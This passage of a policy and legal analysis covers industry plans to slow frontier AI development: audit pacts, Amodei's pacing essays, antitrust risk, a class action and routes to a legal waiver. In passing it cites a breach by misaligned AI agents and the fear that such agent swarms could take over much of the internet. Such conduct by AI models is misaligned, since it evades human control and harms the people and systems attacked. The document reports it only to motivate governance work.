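- An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the pact has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". Nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, so a company could pass every audit without slowing down.

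The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by giving someone the job of checking. But the auditors work for the company, and the board committee that receives their reports answers to the company's shareholders. If a committee ignored an unfavorable audit, outsiders might never know.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the six companies set when they met again on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how its controls will work. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and its board committee will "aim" to have met.

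These deadlines at least let people see who is late. In September the administration was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

### From an open letter to a plan

In the two months before the Accord, developers' own staff and leaders had asked for something stronger. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

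The statement asks the US government to help develop the technical and political tools for a coordinated slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but it doesn't ask anyone to pause. It says that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed among themselves. People who disagree can more easily sign a text that asks only for the option to slow down.

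thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Two things had convinced him. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

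- Each developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says this pacing doesn't mean halting training. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

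The other company heads responded quickly but supported different things.

| Who | Response in September | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace and promised to admit evaluators | Checking, but no limit on speed yet |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Agreed, but thought research was unlikely to slow; companies could withhold new abilities from the public | Releases only |
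| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Publicly agreed with the proposals | No specific limit |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model | Each company decides for itself |

Musk's version of a slowdown, reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, could make coordination harder. If companies kept improving their models but released them later, the most capable systems would spend longer in internal use, where outsiders can see the least. Rivals would also know less about one another's progress, which makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

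Karpf objects that Amodei shouldn't set the pace of the race because he leads a company that is ahead in it and preparing to sell shares. A joint slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, so a company in third place might reasonably hesitate to agree to one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits for its rival to catch up before the two advance together. Amodei instead writes that pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

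Foreign competition also limits the plan. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but now lead by 4 to 6. He attributes part of the change to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model.

Suppose American developers have a six-month lead and drop to half speed while foreign ones continue as before. The lead disappears after 12 months, during which the Americans make six months' normal progress, so the slowdown gains them six months. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 24 months, but they still gain only six. However the companies spread out the slowdown, they can't gain more time than their lead without falling behind. Six months is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

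He therefore wants to slow China as well, through chip controls and protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China Daily, a state newspaper, replied that a safety framework that excludes China is not quite global. The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because if foreign developers rely heavily on copying American models, a slower American frontier would slow them down too.

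In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned from voluntary coordination towards legislation. It proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

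### Why does antitrust law distrust a joint slowdown?

Antitrust law protects competition because competition usually gives customers lower prices and better products. Suppose several companies together sell 20 million AI subscriptions at $10 a month, and each subscription costs $5 to supply. Their combined profit is $100 million a month. If they agree to sell only 15 million, the price might rise to $15 and their profit to $150 million. Five million subscribers lose the service, and the rest pay more.

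An agreement to improve products more slowly can hurt customers too. The price may stay the same, but customers get a worse product than competition would have given them, and the companies save money on research.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that slows down by itself doesn't violate this section, because it hasn't agreed to anything with a competitor. When there is an agreement, courts have two ways to judge it:

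- Under the *per se* rule, the court condemns the agreement without considering the reasons for it. This is the usual treatment of price-fixing and of limits on output, because such deals are so rarely good for competition.
- Under the rule of reason, the court weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against the harm. Most other agreements between competitors get this treatment.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that companies might lose even under the rule of reason, because competitors can't normally defend a restriction by saying that competition itself is unsafe. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

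Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. In the engineers' case, by contrast, clients could at least choose a better engineer. But no company can be sure a court would accept the distinction.

The uncertainty is expensive because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, their losses would total $480 million and the damages $1.44 billion. Even with a 5 per cent chance of losing, the company's expected damages would be $72 million, plus years of legal fees. Its lawyers may therefore advise against an arrangement that is probably legal.

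### Four ways to cooperate

The legal risk to developers depends on what they agree to do. The table is a rough guide to American law, because a court would look at the details of each agreement.

| Cooperation | Likely treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a safety finding | Weighed; low risk | Including prices, release dates or product plans |
| Common test standard | Weighed; moderate risk | Designing the test to shut out smaller rivals |
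| Joint release delay | May be condemned outright | No fixed trigger or end date |
| Joint cap on training | May be condemned outright | Lasting limits that preserve each company's position |

If Heron's developer finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards, it can probably warn competitors without violating antitrust law. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for AI, but notes that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates.

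The Frontier Model Forum already provides a channel for such warnings. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement to share safety information. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) found very few public details of how the agreement works, so it's hard to tell whether members share embarrassing findings or only those that are easy to share.

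Companies could go further and test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, but only with models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. Commercial secrecy could explain it just as well, and clearer law would remove only the fear of regulators.

If developers agree on a common standard for testing whether a model can help with a biological attack, customers and regulators can compare the results. But if the test costs $20 million to run, it may keep a small competitor out of the market. The companies can reduce the legal risk by opening the standard-setting process to others and letting each developer decide what to do about its own results. If they also agree not to release a model that fails, they are agreeing to delay releases together.

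The most detailed plan for a joint delay comes from Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They investigate the problem, find ways to reduce the danger, and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The plan comes in four versions:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
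- Developers agree with one another to pause.
- Developers each sign a contract with the same auditor, who tests their models and can trigger a pause for all of them.
- The law requires developers to test and pause.

The voluntary version carries little legal risk, but a developer may decide not to pause. A direct agreement is more credible but legally riskier, because the commitments and penalties that make it credible are also evidence of an agreement to restrict output. Felstead considers the shared auditor easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. The fourth version mostly avoids the legal problem, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors.

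A joint cap on training would do more for safety than a joint release delay, because it would also slow the development of models that companies use internally. Developers might argue that a cap doesn't restrict output, because they buy computing power rather than sell it. A court could answer that the cap is meant to delay future products. A cap would also be harder to present as a narrow safety measure than a pause after a failed test, because it would last longer and there would be no specific danger to investigate.

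### The lawsuit over Amodei's essay

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

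The plaintiffs allege that the coordination mostly took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They trace its beginnings to the July letter (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

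The plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but they object to companies setting the limits privately. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. The public statements specified no speed, date or limit, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Harm may be just as hard to prove. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the plaintiffs would have to show that Anthropic would have improved them even faster without a deal. Private messages between the companies, if any exist, could change this assessment.

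Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, still described the case as a new lawsuit, and no court appears to have ruled on its merits by early December. The suit may already have had an effect, because companies' lawyers now know that publicly supporting a rival's proposal can bring a class action within days.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, which asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start building public confidence. He is right about the first step in Amodei's plan, because each company can admit evaluators by itself, but the second step involves common limits, which may require an exemption or a law.

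According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies later approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which went further than permission to talk. Senator Josh Hawley, who was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, refused to support a waiver.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more regulation and protection from antitrust law. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks that doesn't require an antitrust exemption.

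Other officials were less hostile but also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet with any developer who had a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held that job under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

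Kanter and Miller are probably right about sharing findings and developing tests. Their assurances help much less with a joint delay or a cap on training, because the companies would be agreeing to compete less. Part of the dispute arises because people use "safety cooperation" to mean both. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law is enough or companies need clearer guidance. By early December, neither Congress nor the agencies appeared to have granted a waiver.

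### Which legal route could work?

| Route | What it could protect | What would remain unsolved | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidance | Sharing findings, common tests, perhaps some short pauses | Customers and state attorneys general could still sue | Justice Department reportedly considering it |
| Business review, in which the Justice Department assesses a specific plan | One well-defined arrangement | The same lawsuits | Available; officials have invited companies to talk |
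| Statutory safe harbour for safety pauses | A temporary pause with a defined trigger | Courts would still weigh the pause | Proposal |
| Statutory exemption for sharing information | Warnings about dangerous abilities or incidents | Agreements about speed | Proposal |
| Rule imposed by government | Pauses and training limits themselves | Whether the rule is any good, and whether foreign developers follow one like it | Amodei has proposed a law; the administration opposes broad regulation |

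Agency guidance would be the quickest option. From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them, so he may support new guidelines even though he dislikes the idea of an exemption. In 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry on the subject, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work.

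Guidance describes what the agencies intend to do, but it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. The September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if the agencies had approved of everything Amodei wrote. A clear statement might be all that companies need to share safety findings, where the law is already favourable. It would protect them much less if they agreed to a joint cap.

Congress could change the law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to weigh qualifying research ventures instead of condemning them outright, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, a company that lost in court would owe $480 million instead of $1.44 billion. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions tied to a demonstrated danger, as long as the process was transparent, time-limited and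 open to review.

Felstead's other model is a 2015 law that exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would stop more lawsuits than guidance could. It would have to be narrow, because companies could otherwise use safety talks to exchange release plans. An independent person could attend the talks and keep a record for regulators.

A legal safe harbour permits companies to slow down but doesn't require them to, so a company that refuses gains customers while the others wait. A government rule would bind that company too, so it comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model. It would also give each company a reason to stop that doesn't depend on trusting its rivals.

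The drawback is that legislators would have to choose the limit, the trigger and the conditions for lifting it, while the companies they were regulating held much of the evidence. A badly chosen limit could entrench today's market leaders, as critics of the waiver fear. Public hearings and an expiry date would reduce that danger, because legislators would have to justify the limit again with newer evidence.

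A state might act before Congress does. The expert group that advised Governor Newsom in November wanted California to have the power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successor. Developers that obeyed such a cap would be following a public rule instead of a private deal, but a federal law overriding state rules could remove the cap.
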